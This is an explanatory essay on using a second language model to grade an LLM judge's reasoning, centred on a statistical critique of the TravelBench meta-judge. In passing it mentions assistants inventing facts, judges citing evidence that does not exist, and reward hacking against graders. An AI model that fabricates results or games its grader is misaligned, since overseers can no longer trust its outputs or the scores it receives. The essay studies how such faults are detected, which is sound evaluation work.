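# Using a second language model to grade an LLM judge's reasoning

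## Judges, meta-judges and what each score measures

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates text, usually text that another model wrote. A developer gives it the text and some criteria, and it returns a verdict, which can be a score, a label, a ranking or a preference between two answers. It often also gives written reasons, called the rationale. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) builds its formal definition around these outputs. Developers turned to judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count overlapping words, often agree poorly with human opinion on open-ended work. But judges tend to favour long answers, or whichever answer comes first, and they sometimes make up their reasons.

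A meta-judge is a second model, or a second call to the same model, that rates an LLM judge's verdict and rationale. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey of the field, calls a meta-judge a judge of judges. The meta-judge receives the prompt and answers that the judge received, along with the judge's evaluation, and its task is to validate, correct or criticise that evaluation.

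Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant for the last train from Leeds to York. The assistant queries a timetable tool, which returns departures at 21:12 and 21:45, but the assistant tells the traveller that the last train leaves at 22:18. A judge reads the trajectory (the full record of the conversation, tool calls and tool results) and gives 5 out of 5 for accuracy, commenting that the departure time matches the tool results. None of the tool results contains 22:18. The judgment is ungrounded, which means that the trajectory does not support the judge's reasons. A meta-judge with the same trajectory could in principle detect this by searching the tool results for 22:18.

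### Three questions about one judgment

One can ask a meta-judge whether that 5 out of 5 is right, whether the judge's reasons are grounded in the material, or whether those reasons, true or not, support a 5. The answers can differ. The table below shows how this can happen with the first two questions if "accuracy" means that a train really leaves at the stated time. In every cell, the judge awards 5 out of 5 and writes that the time matches the search results.

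| | Reasons grounded | Reasons ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict right | The search returned 22:18, and the train runs. | No search returned 22:18, but a 22:18 happens to run. |
| Verdict wrong | The search returned 22:18 from an expired timetable, and no such train runs. | No search returned 22:18, and no such train runs. |

In the top-right cell, the assistant guessed correctly by luck, and the judge credited a search result that does not exist. Anyone who tests the judge only against a reference label, meaning a human or objectively checked answer, will count this judgment as correct. In the bottom-left cell, the judge read the trajectory properly and gave plausible reasons, but its verdict is wrong because the timetable was wrong. The table also depends on how the rubric defines "accuracy". If it meant fidelity to the tool results, the verdict would be right exactly when the reasons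 were grounded, and two of the four cells would be empty.

LLM judges sometimes reach the right verdict for poor reasons. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven judges choose between a sound answer and one with a planted error. When a judge chose correctly, another model checked whether its rationale identified the relevant error or criterion or merely restated the verdict. On 245 hard items, the share of correct verdicts with a supporting rationale ranged from 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 91.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The ranking is unreliable, because the 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 11% to 78%, which suggests that its share is based on only a handful of rationales.

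*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) provides cleaner evidence because its test was designed to expose judges that flag faulty answers for the wrong reason. The judges reviewed answers that cite internet technical standards, some of which had been replaced by a later standard. A judge got credit for flagging a faulty answer only if it said that the cited standard had been replaced. Each faulty answer also had a twin whose question was dated before the replacement existed, which made the same citation correct. In a pilot, one open model with 32 billion parameters flagged almost every old citation regardless of the question's date, so it would have looked like an excellent detector if tested only on the faulty answers.

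The same experiment included a case similar to the expired timetable. Shah and colleagues gave the judges a record of which standards had been replaced, but deleted half its links, so that some replaced standards appeared to be in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 such faults from the documents' text alone, and 1 of 24 when it also had the damaged record. It passed most of the missed answers without stating any finding, which leaves a meta-judge no reasons to check. A meta-judge given the same record might well make the same mistake, though the experiment did not include a meta-judge.

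A judge's reasoning can be accurate and still not support its score. In the train example, the judge might correctly remark that no search returned 22:18 and then award a 5 anyway. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) reports this pattern in the grading of students' mathematics. In two of its worked cases, the judge names the student's key error and still gives too high a mark. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured support separately from correctness. An auditor model saw the response, the criterion, the critique and the verdict, and decided only whether the critique supported the verdict. To measure correctness, they compared verdicts with a majority vote of three stronger models, which is a weaker standard than human labels. When the judges gave ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true-or-false verdicts, the smaller judge became more accurate in three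 of its four settings, while support fell in seven of the eight settings across both judges, so accuracy rose as support fell in at least two settings.

Some meta-judges assess these questions separately. Meta-verifiers for mathematical proofs, such as the one that Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained for *DeepSeekMath-V2*, check whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) uses the same division. Other meta-judges combine several criteria into one score. In *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025) rate each judgment from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including accuracy, logical soundness, fairness and clarity, and take a weighted average. Accuracy has a weight of 0.2, so a judgment that gets 3 for accuracy and 5 for everything else averages 4.6 and passes their threshold of 4.5.

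### What the meta-judge sees, returns and changes

Silva and colleagues sort meta-judges by their inputs, outputs, decision criteria and prompts, drawing mainly on four studies from 2024 and 2025. The input matters most because it limits which of the three questions a meta-judge can answer.

The sparsest checks give the checker only the rubric, the score and the written justification. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) describes such a check for human experts' grades. A reviewer compares the rubric's wording for the awarded score with the expert's justification and looks for a mismatch. This can reveal that the reasons fail to support the score, but the Leeds judgment would pass because a sentence of praise is consistent with a 5. A meta-judge needs the original material to do better. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM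 Debate* (2026), where two models argue over the grading of an essay, the evaluator receives the whole context that each debater had, including the essay, and scores the quality of the justification separately from its grounding in specific passages.

A third kind of input is a reference label. The meta-verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) receives expert annotations of each proof, with instructions to assess the judge strictly against them. It can then address the first question, but only for proofs that an expert has already marked. This approach suits testing and training, which is how *AdvancedMathBench* uses it, but it can't filter new material, which has no annotations.

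Silva and colleagues conclude that stacking models has limited value, since the models share similar biases and meta-judging mostly checks internal consistency rather than truth. That seems right for a meta-judge that sees only the judgment, but too sweeping for one that also has the tool results. Such a meta-judge can check that 22:18 is absent from those results, so it can catch a judge's comment that contradicts them even when the comment is consistent with the score. Whether a given model actually checks the tool results has to be tested.

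Meta-judges also differ in what they return, which may be a score, as in the seven-criterion rubric, or a yes or no, as with Zhang and colleagues' auditor. In *CAPE* (2025), the meta-verifier scores each issue that the judge reported, and the system drops those below a threshold. The share of invented issues fell from 19% to 4%. In Meta-Rewarding, a training method that Silva and colleagues cover, the model compares two judgments of the same answer and picks the better one.

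Some second models rewrite the judgment. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, gave six models their own first judgments back and told them to correct any errors in the verdict or the explanation. Nearly all combinations of model and prompt got worse. Average F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) fell by about 0.01 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and by more for two small open models. These models are now old, and repairing a judgment is harder than flagging it, so the result is stronger evidence against revision than against filtering.

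Systems use the meta-judge's score in different ways. Li, Mohamud and colleagues discard any judgment that scores below their threshold. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a travel-planning benchmark, instead lowers the judge's score by multiplying it by a fifth of the meta-judge's score. Shao and colleagues use the rating in training, giving the judge more reward when the meta-judge rates its analysis higher. If the meta-judge wrongly faults the judge's reasoning, the first method loses a sound judgment, the second unfairly penalizes the model under test, and the third teaches the judge to avoid sound criticism.

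### Counting the errors

In an invented example, a meta-judge reads 100 judgments and flags 17. Ten of the 100 are bad, meaning that their verdict is wrong, so the base rate of bad judgments is 10%. Counting ungrounded judgments instead would give different numbers.

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad judgments | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound judgments | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| All | 17 | 83 | 100 |

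The catch rate is the share of bad judgments that the meta-judge flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound judgments that it flags, 9 of 90, or 10%. The precision of the kept set is the share of kept judgments that are correct, 81 of 83, or 97.6%. Without a filter, precision would be 90%, and flagging 17 judgments at random would on average leave it unchanged.

This meta-judge is a fairly good filter, though more than half of the judgments it flags are sound. It agrees with the reference labels on 89 judgments out of 100, while a meta-judge that approves everything agrees on 90. Accuracy therefore ranks a useless filter above a useful one when bad judgments are rare enough, so evaluations need to report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

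Precision depends on the base rate too. If b is the base rate of bad judgments, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, then the sound judgments the filter keeps make up (1 − b)(1 − f) of all judgments, and the bad ones it keeps make up b(1 − c). Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both. If c stays at 80% and f at 10% but half of the 100 judgments are bad, the filter keeps 45 sound judgments and 10 bad ones. Precision drops to 81.8%, although the meta-judge is no worse. Precision is therefore of little use for assessing a meta-judge unless the base rate is reported with it.

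The share of judgments that pass is a poor guide to the share that are sound. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relation for judges, and the same relation holds for meta-judges. The pass rate equals the share of sound judgments times the chance that a sound one passes, plus the share of unsound judgments times the chance that an unsound one passes. In the example, 90% of the judgments are sound, but the pass rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 83%.

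Published studies use other names for these quantities, and the same name can mean different things in different studies. Li, Mohamud and colleagues call a judgment "positive" if the meta-judge accepts it, so a false positive is a bad judgment that the meta-judge accepts. In *AdvancedMathBench*, a false positive is a false alarm, meaning a fault that the judge reported but the experts did not find. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* counts a rationale as positive if it supports its verdict. It reports that its rationale checker made no false positives and 12.8% false negatives against one human annotator, on 120 rationales. The checker therefore caught every bad rationale in the sample and raised false alarms on 12.8% of the good ones, which works out at 10 of 78 given the reported 91.7% agreement. The annotator could see the checker's labels, which may have raised the agreement.

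### Two senses of calibration

A calibration score is a rating used to adjust or discard a judgment. In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a benchmark for planning group trips, a second model reviews the judge's reasoning and produces a calibration score from 1 to 5. The benchmark multiplies the judge's result by one-fifth of this score, as Cheng and colleagues do in theirs, so a 5 leaves the result unchanged and a 4 reduces it by a fifth.

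A judge is statistically well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it proves right, so that about 90% of the verdicts it gives a 90% chance of being correct are correct. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the usual test, which groups predictions into bins by stated probability and compares each bin's average with the share that were correct. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with 490 pairs of answers, in which a judge stated the probability that answer A was better. In the bin from 0.8 to 1.0, the stated probabilities averaged 0.88, and A won 76% of the time. In the next bin down, they averaged 0.69, and A won only 46% of the time.

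A calibration score of 4 becomes a multiplier of 0.8, but that doesn't mean the judgment has an 80% chance of being sound. Nor does a 5 mean a 100% chance. To find out how often judgments that score 5 are sound, someone has to label a set of them and count. The share might be 97% or 70%, and the multiplier would be 1 either way. Confusingly, the labelled data for such a test is also named after calibration. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a "calibration dataset", which both humans and the judge have marked, to estimate how often the judge accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones.

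## The TravelBench meta-judge, which gave 1,450 of 1,500 judgments the top score

TravelBench is a benchmark for AI travel assistants that uses real requests from users of Amap, Alibaba's map service. Cheng, Hu and colleagues introduced it in *TravelBench* (2025), and Cheng and colleagues published the final version in July 2026 as *Beyond Itinerary Planning*, whose multiplier was mentioned above. They print the meta-judge's full prompt and count the scores it gave, so readers can compare their instructions to the meta-judge with how their formula uses its answer.

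TravelBench has 1,100 requests. In 500, the assistant must answer without asking the user anything. In another 500, it can question a simulated user, played by GPT-4.1, whose preferences it doesn't know. The last 100 are impossible because the assistant lacks a tool or some essential information, and it passes if its first reply contains an agreed tag. A text search can score those, so the judge and meta-judge are needed only for the other 1,000. Neither model has an answer key for these 1,000 requests, a gap that *TREK* (2026), another travel benchmark, lists in its comparison of rival benchmarks.

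### From ratings to a final score

Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google model, is both the judge and the meta-judge. Cheng and colleagues set its temperature to 0, which makes it always choose the most probable next word. The judge reads the request, background such as the user's location, the tool definitions, and the conversation with its tool calls and results. It rates how well the assistant planned and used its tools, how faithfully it extracted information from the results, and how clearly it presented the answer. In conversations with the simulated user, it also rates the assistant's questions. For each dimension, the judge writes its reasons and then picks one of five ratings, from "Very Poor" to "Excellent", scored from 1 to 5.

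Let m be the mean of these ratings, s the meta-judge's score from 1 to 5, and e the share of the assistant's tool calls that break the tool's specification. The final score is

(m − 1)/4 × s/5 × (1 − e)

The first factor is the raw score, which runs from 0 to 1. The last factor penalizes malformed calls, such as those missing an argument, but not unnecessary ones, as *TREK* also notes. The benchmark averages the final scores over all trajectories and reports the average out of 100.

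If this judge rates the Leeds assistant 5 for planning, 5 for extraction and 4 for presentation, the mean is 4.67 and the raw score is 0.92. If the meta-judge then detects that 22:18 appears in none of the tool results and rates the judgment "Average", which is a 3, the score drops to 0.55. The judge's rubric gives invented facts the lowest rating for extraction, so a careful judge might have given 5, 1 and 4, for a raw score of 0.58, which is close to the corrected score.

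That is partly luck, because Cheng and colleagues never ask the meta-judge to estimate the ideal multiplier, which is the deserved score divided by the score given (about 0.64 here). They ask it how good the evaluation is. A rating of "Poor" would have been just as fair for an evaluation that missed an invented train, and it would have lowered the score to 0.37.

The multiplier also can't go below 0.2. The judge's prompt includes an example in which an assistant invents a flight number and gets "Very Poor", "Very Poor" and "Poor", for a raw score of 0.08. If a judge missed the invention and gave three ratings of "Excellent", the assistant would still score 0.20 with the lowest possible meta-rating.

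### The meta-judge's instructions

Cheng and colleagues give two reasons for adding a meta-judge. In spot checks, they had found a few cases where the judge's scores were too high, for example because it missed an invented fact. They also wanted some protection against reward hacking, where a model in training learns to exploit weaknesses in its grader.

The meta-judge receives everything the judge saw, along with the judge's ratings and reasons. Its task is to assess the evaluation without grading the conversation afresh. The prompt lists five criteria:

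- Score accuracy: whether each rating fits what the assistant did. Overestimates and underestimates both count as faults.
- Evidence: whether the judge's reasons cite particular turns, tool parameters and tool outputs, or stay general.
- Strictness: whether the judge enforced the benchmark's hard rules, and whether it was too lenient or too harsh.
- Coverage: whether the judge overlooked serious problems or important strengths.
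- Coherence: whether the ratings fit each other and the reasons. A rationale that describes severe hallucination next to a rating of "good" would fail.

Most of the hard rules forbid the assistant from making things up. The parameters of a tool call must come from the conversation or an earlier tool result, and the tool results must support every factual claim in the final answer. For example, the assistant must not draw a conclusion about the distance between two places before looking them up. If a tool returns an error or nothing, the assistant should try again or ask the user. The meta-judge checks whether the judge noticed and penalized breaches of these rules.

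Finally, the meta-judge checks whether it would give the same overall level. It doesn't have to redo the scoring, and it already has the judge's ratings, so its opinion isn't independent. A cleaner procedure would have the meta-judge grade the conversation before it receives those ratings. The judge's prompt also contains the same hard rules, so the same model largely repeats checks it has already made, and it may well repeat its mistakes.

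These criteria cover the verdict, whether the reasons are grounded, and whether they support the verdict, but the meta-judge must give a single grade from "Very Poor" to "Excellent". Its prompt doesn't weight the criteria or define the five grades, although the judge's prompt defines every level of every dimension. A "Good" could mean that the judge slightly overrated the assistant, slightly underrated it, or rated it correctly but cited too little evidence. You could usually tell which from the meta-judge's written reasoning, but the formula uses only the grade, and a "Good" always lowers the assistant's score by a fifth.

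### The test on 1,500 trajectories

Cheng and colleagues ran the meta-judge on judgments of 1,500 multi-turn trajectories from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. That number matches three runs of the 500 multi-turn requests.

| Meta-judge's score | Multiplier | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1,450 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The counts in the table add up to 1,489 judgments, 11 short of the 1,500 total. Cheng and colleagues write that 50 judgments, or 3.3%, received a penalty, but the table gives scores for only 39 of them. Because the meta-judge has to reply in a strict format, some replies may have been unreadable, but the paper doesn't mention the discrepancy.

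The authors then inspected the 50 flagged cases by hand. They found that the meta-judge had caught errors the judge had missed, mostly invented facts, and that worse inventions tended to get lower scores. This is decent evidence that the flags were sound. It would be stronger if the authors had reported how many of the 50 flags were correct, or if the inspectors had checked a mix of flagged and unflagged judgments without knowing which was which. People who know that a model has flagged a case are likely to look harder for a fault in it.

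TravelBench reports no inspection of the 1,450 judgments that passed, so we don't know how many of them were bad. We therefore can't calculate what share of all the bad judgments the meta-judge caught, even if it was right about all 50 that it flagged.

### How close the judge came to human ratings

In a separate study comparing the judge with people, three annotators each rated 100 of GPT-5.1's multi-turn trajectories on the same four dimensions. The judge's ratings differed from an individual annotator's by 0.52 points on average, while the annotators' ratings differed from the median of the three by 0.48. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people almost as well as people agree with each other.

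The two figures measure different things. The median of three ratings is always one of the three, so at least one annotator always has an error of zero. If the annotators give 3, 4 and 5, their average distance from the median is 0.67, but the average distance between two annotators is 1.33. The second average is always twice the first, so two annotators in this study differed by 0.96 points on average, nearly a full level.

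The judge did better than the comparison suggests. No rating can be closer to three annotators, on average, than their median, so 0.48 was the lowest error any judge could have achieved. Each point of distance from the median adds at least a third of a point to a judge's average error. The judge's error was 0.04 above that minimum, so its ratings were on average at most 0.12 points from the human median, or 0.15 allowing for rounding.

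That is good evidence about the judge's typical ratings of GPT-5.1. However, Cheng and colleagues refined their prompts by repeatedly checking small batches of data by hand, and they don't say whether those batches included any of the 100 test trajectories.

This result is much weaker evidence about the rare failures that the meta-judge is there to catch. If the meta-judge flags 3.3% of judgments, a sample of 100 should contain about three flagged ones. Even if all three were two points too high on all four dimensions, they would add only 0.06 to the average distance from the human median, which is easily consistent with the result. Cheng and colleagues also don't compare the human ratings with the scores after the multiplier, which would directly test whether the meta-judge brings scores closer to human opinion.

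The agreement may also be weaker for other assistants. *GroupTravelBench*, which has the same lead author and uses the same model in both roles, tested its judge on 25 trajectories from each of four assistants. The judge's error was 0.77 and the minimum possible was 0.62, a gap nearly four times as large as GPT-5.1's in TravelBench. Group trips are a harder task with a different rubric, and either difference could also explain the larger gap.

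Cheng and colleagues also scored the same trajectories three times to see whether the results were stable. GPT-5.1's overall score was 75.04, 75.04 and 75.05, and the standard deviation for each of the four assistants tested was 0.01 or 0.02. These are final scores, so they include the meta-judge's multiplier. But a model at temperature 0 gives nearly the same answer to the same input every time. If it overlooks an invented departure time once, it will probably do so on all three runs, and the score will be wrong by the same amount each time. The overall score also averages over many trajectories, which hides changes in individual judgments. A third of it comes from the 100 impossible requests, where the text search always gives the same result. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, which is why they offer the human study.

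### Harsh judgments and vague ones

The multiplier is never greater than 1, so the meta-judge can only lower a score or leave it unchanged. Yet it is instructed to mark down judgments that are too harsh as well as ones that are too generous.

When the judge is too harsh, a meta-judge that is better at detecting errors makes the benchmark less accurate. Suppose a trajectory deserves a 4 on every dimension, for a raw score of 0.75, but the judge gives it all 2s, for a raw score of 0.25. A meta-judge that follows its instructions well will detect the underestimate and might rate the judgment "Poor", which multiplies the score by 0.4 and lowers it to 0.10. A meta-judge that missed the error and rated the judgment "Excellent" would have left the score at 0.25, which is closer to the correct 0.75.

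Vague judgments cause a similar problem. Suppose the judge correctly gives all 4s but explains them in a few general sentences without citing any tool results. The instructions treat this as a fault, so the meta-judge could reasonably rate the judgment "Good". The score then drops from 0.75 to 0.60, as if the assistant had averaged 3.4 instead of 4, only because of how the judge explained its scores. If the judge writes vaguer reasons about some assistants than others, perhaps because their conversations are longer, the benchmark will put those assistants at a disadvantage.

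In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues defend the multiplier, arguing that a low meta-score doesn't penalize the assistant for a weak judge. They say the meta-judge lowers a score when it finds a problem in the trajectory that the judge missed, so the deduction reflects a real fault of the assistant's. They add that this happens in only about 3% of cases.

The 50 flagged cases fit this account, since most involved invented facts. But the defence depends on the meta-judge ignoring part of its prompt, and GPT-5.1's trajectories are a poor test because their average rating was about 4, which left limited room for the judge to be far too harsh. DeepSeek-R1's would be a better test. Its raw score was 79 on single-turn requests but only 38 on multi-turn ones, which corresponds to an average rating of about 2.5. Some of those low ratings could be underestimates, and any that the meta-judge recognized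 as too low would have fallen further.

The formula would be easy to fix. The meta-judge could report whether a score was too high or too low, and the multiplier could apply only to scores that were too high. When the judge's reasons were vague, it could regrade the trajectory. At around 50 flags per 1,500 judgments, a person could regrade every flagged trajectory, which would correct errors in both directions.

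### How much each assistant lost

Cheng and colleagues don't publish the average meta-score for each assistant, but one can estimate its effect from their main results, which give each assistant's raw score, tool-error rate and final score. Reducing the raw score by the tool-error rate gives roughly the score the assistant would have received without a meta-judge. Subtracting the final score from this estimate shows roughly how much the meta-judge lowered the score.

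| Assistant and request type | Raw score | Tool errors | Raw score less tool errors | Final score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, multi-turn | 75.17 | 3.97% | 72.19 | 71.31 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.1, single-turn | 75.98 | 1.76% | 74.64 | 73.81 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, multi-turn | 86.36 | 1.55% | 85.02 | 82.80 | 2.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, single-turn | 87.01 | 0.57% | 86.51 | 83.29 | 3.22 |
| Qwen-Plus, single-turn | 84.86 | 2.16% | 83.03 | 82.64 | 0.39 |
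| MiniMax-M2, multi-turn | 78.44 | 15.37% | 66.38 | 66.79 | −0.41 |
| MiniMax-M2, single-turn | 81.46 | 17.99% | 66.81 | 68.12 | −1.31 |

The gap is negative in the MiniMax-M2 rows, which a meta-judge that can't raise scores can't cause, so the estimate is only approximate. The benchmark applies the penalties to each trajectory and then averages, while this estimate multiplies the averages. For example, if one trajectory has a raw score of 1.0 and no tool errors, and another has a raw score of 0.2 and errors in half its calls, the average raw score is 0.6 and the average error rate is 25%. That gives an estimate of 0.45, but the true average after the tool penalty is 0.55. The estimate is too low when tool errors cluster in trajectories with low raw scores, as they may for MiniMax-M2. The underestimate can be large for an assistant that gets 15% or more of its calls wrong.

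The published distribution for GPT-5.1 can be used to check the estimated gap of 0.88 points. If the flags fell evenly on high-scoring and low-scoring trajectories, the meta-scores would lower the model's multi-turn result by 0.6 to 0.9 points, depending on the 11 missing scores. The estimate is within that range.

DeepSeek-V3.2's larger loss is unlikely to be an artefact. On single-turn requests, its final score was 3.72 points below its raw score. It made few tool errors on these requests, and they can explain at most 0.57 points of the loss, assuming that the published error rate is an average over trajectories. The meta-judge's penalty must then account for at least 3.15 points, while GPT-5.1 lost only 2.17 points on the same type of request from both penalties combined.

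So the rate of about 3% for GPT-5.1's trajectories probably doesn't hold for every assistant. Where the scores are known, the 39 penalized judgments lost about a third of their points on average. If DeepSeek-V3.2's penalized judgments lost as much, the meta-judge penalized about one in nine of that assistant's single-turn judgments.

The judge may have overrated DeepSeek-V3.2. Its raw scores were the highest in both groups of requests, which left the most room for overrating, and its polished answers may have contained invented details that the judge missed. But the same numbers could arise if the judge tended to give little justification for high ratings. Someone would have to read the flagged DeepSeek-V3.2 judgments to tell which explanation is right, and the published inspection covered only GPT-5.1. This matters for comparing the assistants because the meta-judge's deductions cut DeepSeek-V3.2's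 lead over Qwen-Plus on single-turn requests from about 3.5 points to 0.65.

The choice of model for the two roles seems to matter even more. In an earlier version of the paper, GPT-5.1 was both judge and meta-judge, and the penalties were much larger. On single-turn requests, the six assistants tested kept 77% to 81% of their raw scores after both penalties, compared with 97% or 98% in the later version. The earlier version doesn't give tool-error rates, but if they were close to the later ones (around 2% or less), GPT-5.1's average meta-score was about 4, while Gemini's was nearly 5. GPT-5.1 may have been a worse judge, a stricter meta-judge or both, and the prompts may also have changed between versions.

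## What a score distribution piled at the maximum can show

When a meta-judge gives almost every judgment the top score, the judge may nearly always be right, or the meta-judge may rarely object to anything, including bad judgments. The scores alone can't show which is true, so they don't establish the conclusions of two papers that report such distributions. Cheng and colleagues penalized only 3.3% of TravelBench judgments and concluded that their judge is generally reliable. *GroupTravelBench* reports an even higher share of top scores, with 15,351 of 15,596 judgments (98.4%) receiving a 5, and concludes that the judge's reasoning is almost always well grounded.

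### The flag rate

Let b again be the base rate of bad judgments, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. Adding the flagged bad judgments to the flagged sound ones gives

flag rate = b·c + (1 − b)·f

Epidemiologists use the same relation to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to LLM judges. A score distribution gives only the left-hand side, which leaves one equation with three unknowns.

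TravelBench's flag rate is 3.3%, or 50 judgments in 1,500. If none of those flags were false alarms, the number of bad judgments is 50 divided by the catch rate.

| Catch rate | Bad judgments | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56 | 50 | 6 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 25% | 200 | 50 | 150 |

All three rows produce the same pile of 1,450 passes. Almost every pass is sound in the top row, but about one in ten is bad in the bottom row.

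False alarms widen the range further. With a catch rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, there would be 42 bad judgments instead of 100, and 29 of the 50 flags would be mistakes. A meta-judge that flagged one judgment in 30 at random would also flag 3.3% of them, however good or bad the judge was.

If someone has measured c and f on labelled data, they can solve the equation for the base rate:

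b = (flag rate − f) / (c − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends the equivalent correction for a judge's raw scores. When flags are rare, the corrected estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. At a catch rate of 50%, the estimate falls from 100 bad judgments to 11 if the false-alarm rate is 3% instead of 0%. Ruling out a 3% rate would take a labelled set with about a hundred sound judgments, none of them flagged.

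Cheng and colleagues inspected their 50 flagged cases, which makes a high false-alarm rate unlikely for TravelBench. *GroupTravelBench* reports no such inspection of its 245 flags, and its comparison with human ratings suggests that the judge was less accurate than the pile of maximum scores implies. By the same reasoning as for TravelBench, the judge's ratings were on average 0.15 to 0.45 points from the human median. If every difference were a single point, the judge would have differed from the median on 15% to 45% of ratings. Many of those would be reasonable differences of opinion, since the annotators also disagreed with each other. Still, the meta-judge objected to only 1.6% of judgments, even though each judgment contains five ratings.

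### Reading a sample of the passes

The most direct way to choose between the three rows is to read a random sample of the judgments that passed. A sample of 100 of TravelBench's 1,450 passes would contain, on average, 0.4 bad judgments if the catch rate were 90%, 3.4 if it were 50% and 10 if it were 25%. If readers found no bad judgments in the sample, a catch rate of 25% would be practically impossible, and 50% would be unlikely.

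The rule of three gives the limit more exactly. If a share p of the passes is bad, the chance that n randomly chosen passes include no bad ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true share were higher than 3/n, a sample with no bad passes would turn up less than 5% of the time, so people use 3/n as a 95% upper limit.

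For 100 clean passes, the limit is about 3%, or 43 of the 1,450. If all 50 flags were correct, the meta-judge could have caught as few as 50 of 93 bad judgments, or 54%. The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes.

| Passes read, none bad | Upper limit on share bad | Bad passes among 1,450 | Lower limit on catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 84 | 37% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 43 | 54% |
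| 300 | 1.0% | 14 | 78% |

These limits are slightly pessimistic for large samples, because reading 300 of the 1,450 passes leaves fewer that could contain undiscovered errors. Even allowing for that, someone would have to read about 570 passes without finding an error to show that the catch rate was above 90%. A sample with some errors can still be useful. One bad judgment among 100 would raise the upper limit to 4.7% and reduce the lower limit on the catch rate to 43%.

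The calculation assumes a random sample and readers who can recognize a bad judgment, both of which depend on the design of the audit. Checking 100 items is not unusual for a benchmark. Cheng and colleagues had three annotators check 100 of their impossible requests, and the majority agreed with the benchmark's label on 97 (exact 95% interval, 91.5% to 99.4%). The same check on 100 passes would have given an upper bound on how many errors the meta-judge missed.

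### Correlation and kappa when most ratings are the same

People who label judgments also disagree with each other, and researchers usually measure their agreement with a correlation or kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. Both tend to fall when nearly all the ratings are at the top of the scale.

The correlation between two raters' scores depends on how much the items differ in quality. Suppose two raters each judge an item's true quality with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.5 points. If true quality has a standard deviation of one point, their ratings will correlate at 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. If nearly all the items are good, and true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.25 points, the correlation drops to 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.25), or 0.2, even though the raters are just as precise and differ from each other by the same amount as before.

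Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus that expected agreement. The expected agreement is calculated from how often the raters use each score. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), the raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, yet kappa was 0.00. This happens when one rater gives all 14 the same score and the other gives that score to 13, because the expected agreement is then also 13 in 14. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a negative kappa, −0.11, for two annotators who gave identical ratings 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point.

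In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 analysed European Court of Human Rights cases about freedom of expression and predicted whether the court had found a violation. Three senior law students rated 60 of these analyses, covering 22 cases. For each of four standard steps in the legal argument, they marked whether it was present, then rated how comprehensive it was from 1 to 5 against the court's own reasoning.

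The students agreed 97% of the time on whether a step was present, but kappa was only 0.14. They rated comprehensiveness within a point of each other 87% of the time, but the corresponding statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.09. Raina and colleagues call these low values a known artefact of ratings that cluster at the top of the scale.

The arithmetic partly supports them. Their published figures imply that the students marked a step absent only 13 times in 720. If the students had placed those 13 marks at random, they would have agreed about 96.5% of the time, close to the 96.9% they actually reached.

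But the low kappa is also informative. The 13 marks fell on 11 different steps, and no step was marked absent by all three students. When one student marked a step absent, there was only about a 15% chance that another given student had too, which is close to the kappa of 0.14. The 97% mostly reflects steps that were plainly there, while kappa reflects the few that someone thought were missing. With only 11 disputed steps, neither number precisely measures how well law students can spot a missing step. Even so, high overall agreement among the people who check a meta-judge doesn't establish that they can find rare faults themselves.

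Some researchers replace kappa with Gwet's AC1, whose chance term shrinks as ratings bunch together. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) does this for validation sets skewed by design. On the law students' marks for present and absent steps, AC1 would be about 0.97, which would hide their failure to agree on absences. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning from the statisticians Vach and Gerke that AC1 models chance differently, so it isn't a corrected estimate of what kappa measures. A table that counts every combination of the raters' scores is more informative, because readers can use it to work out agreement on the rare category.

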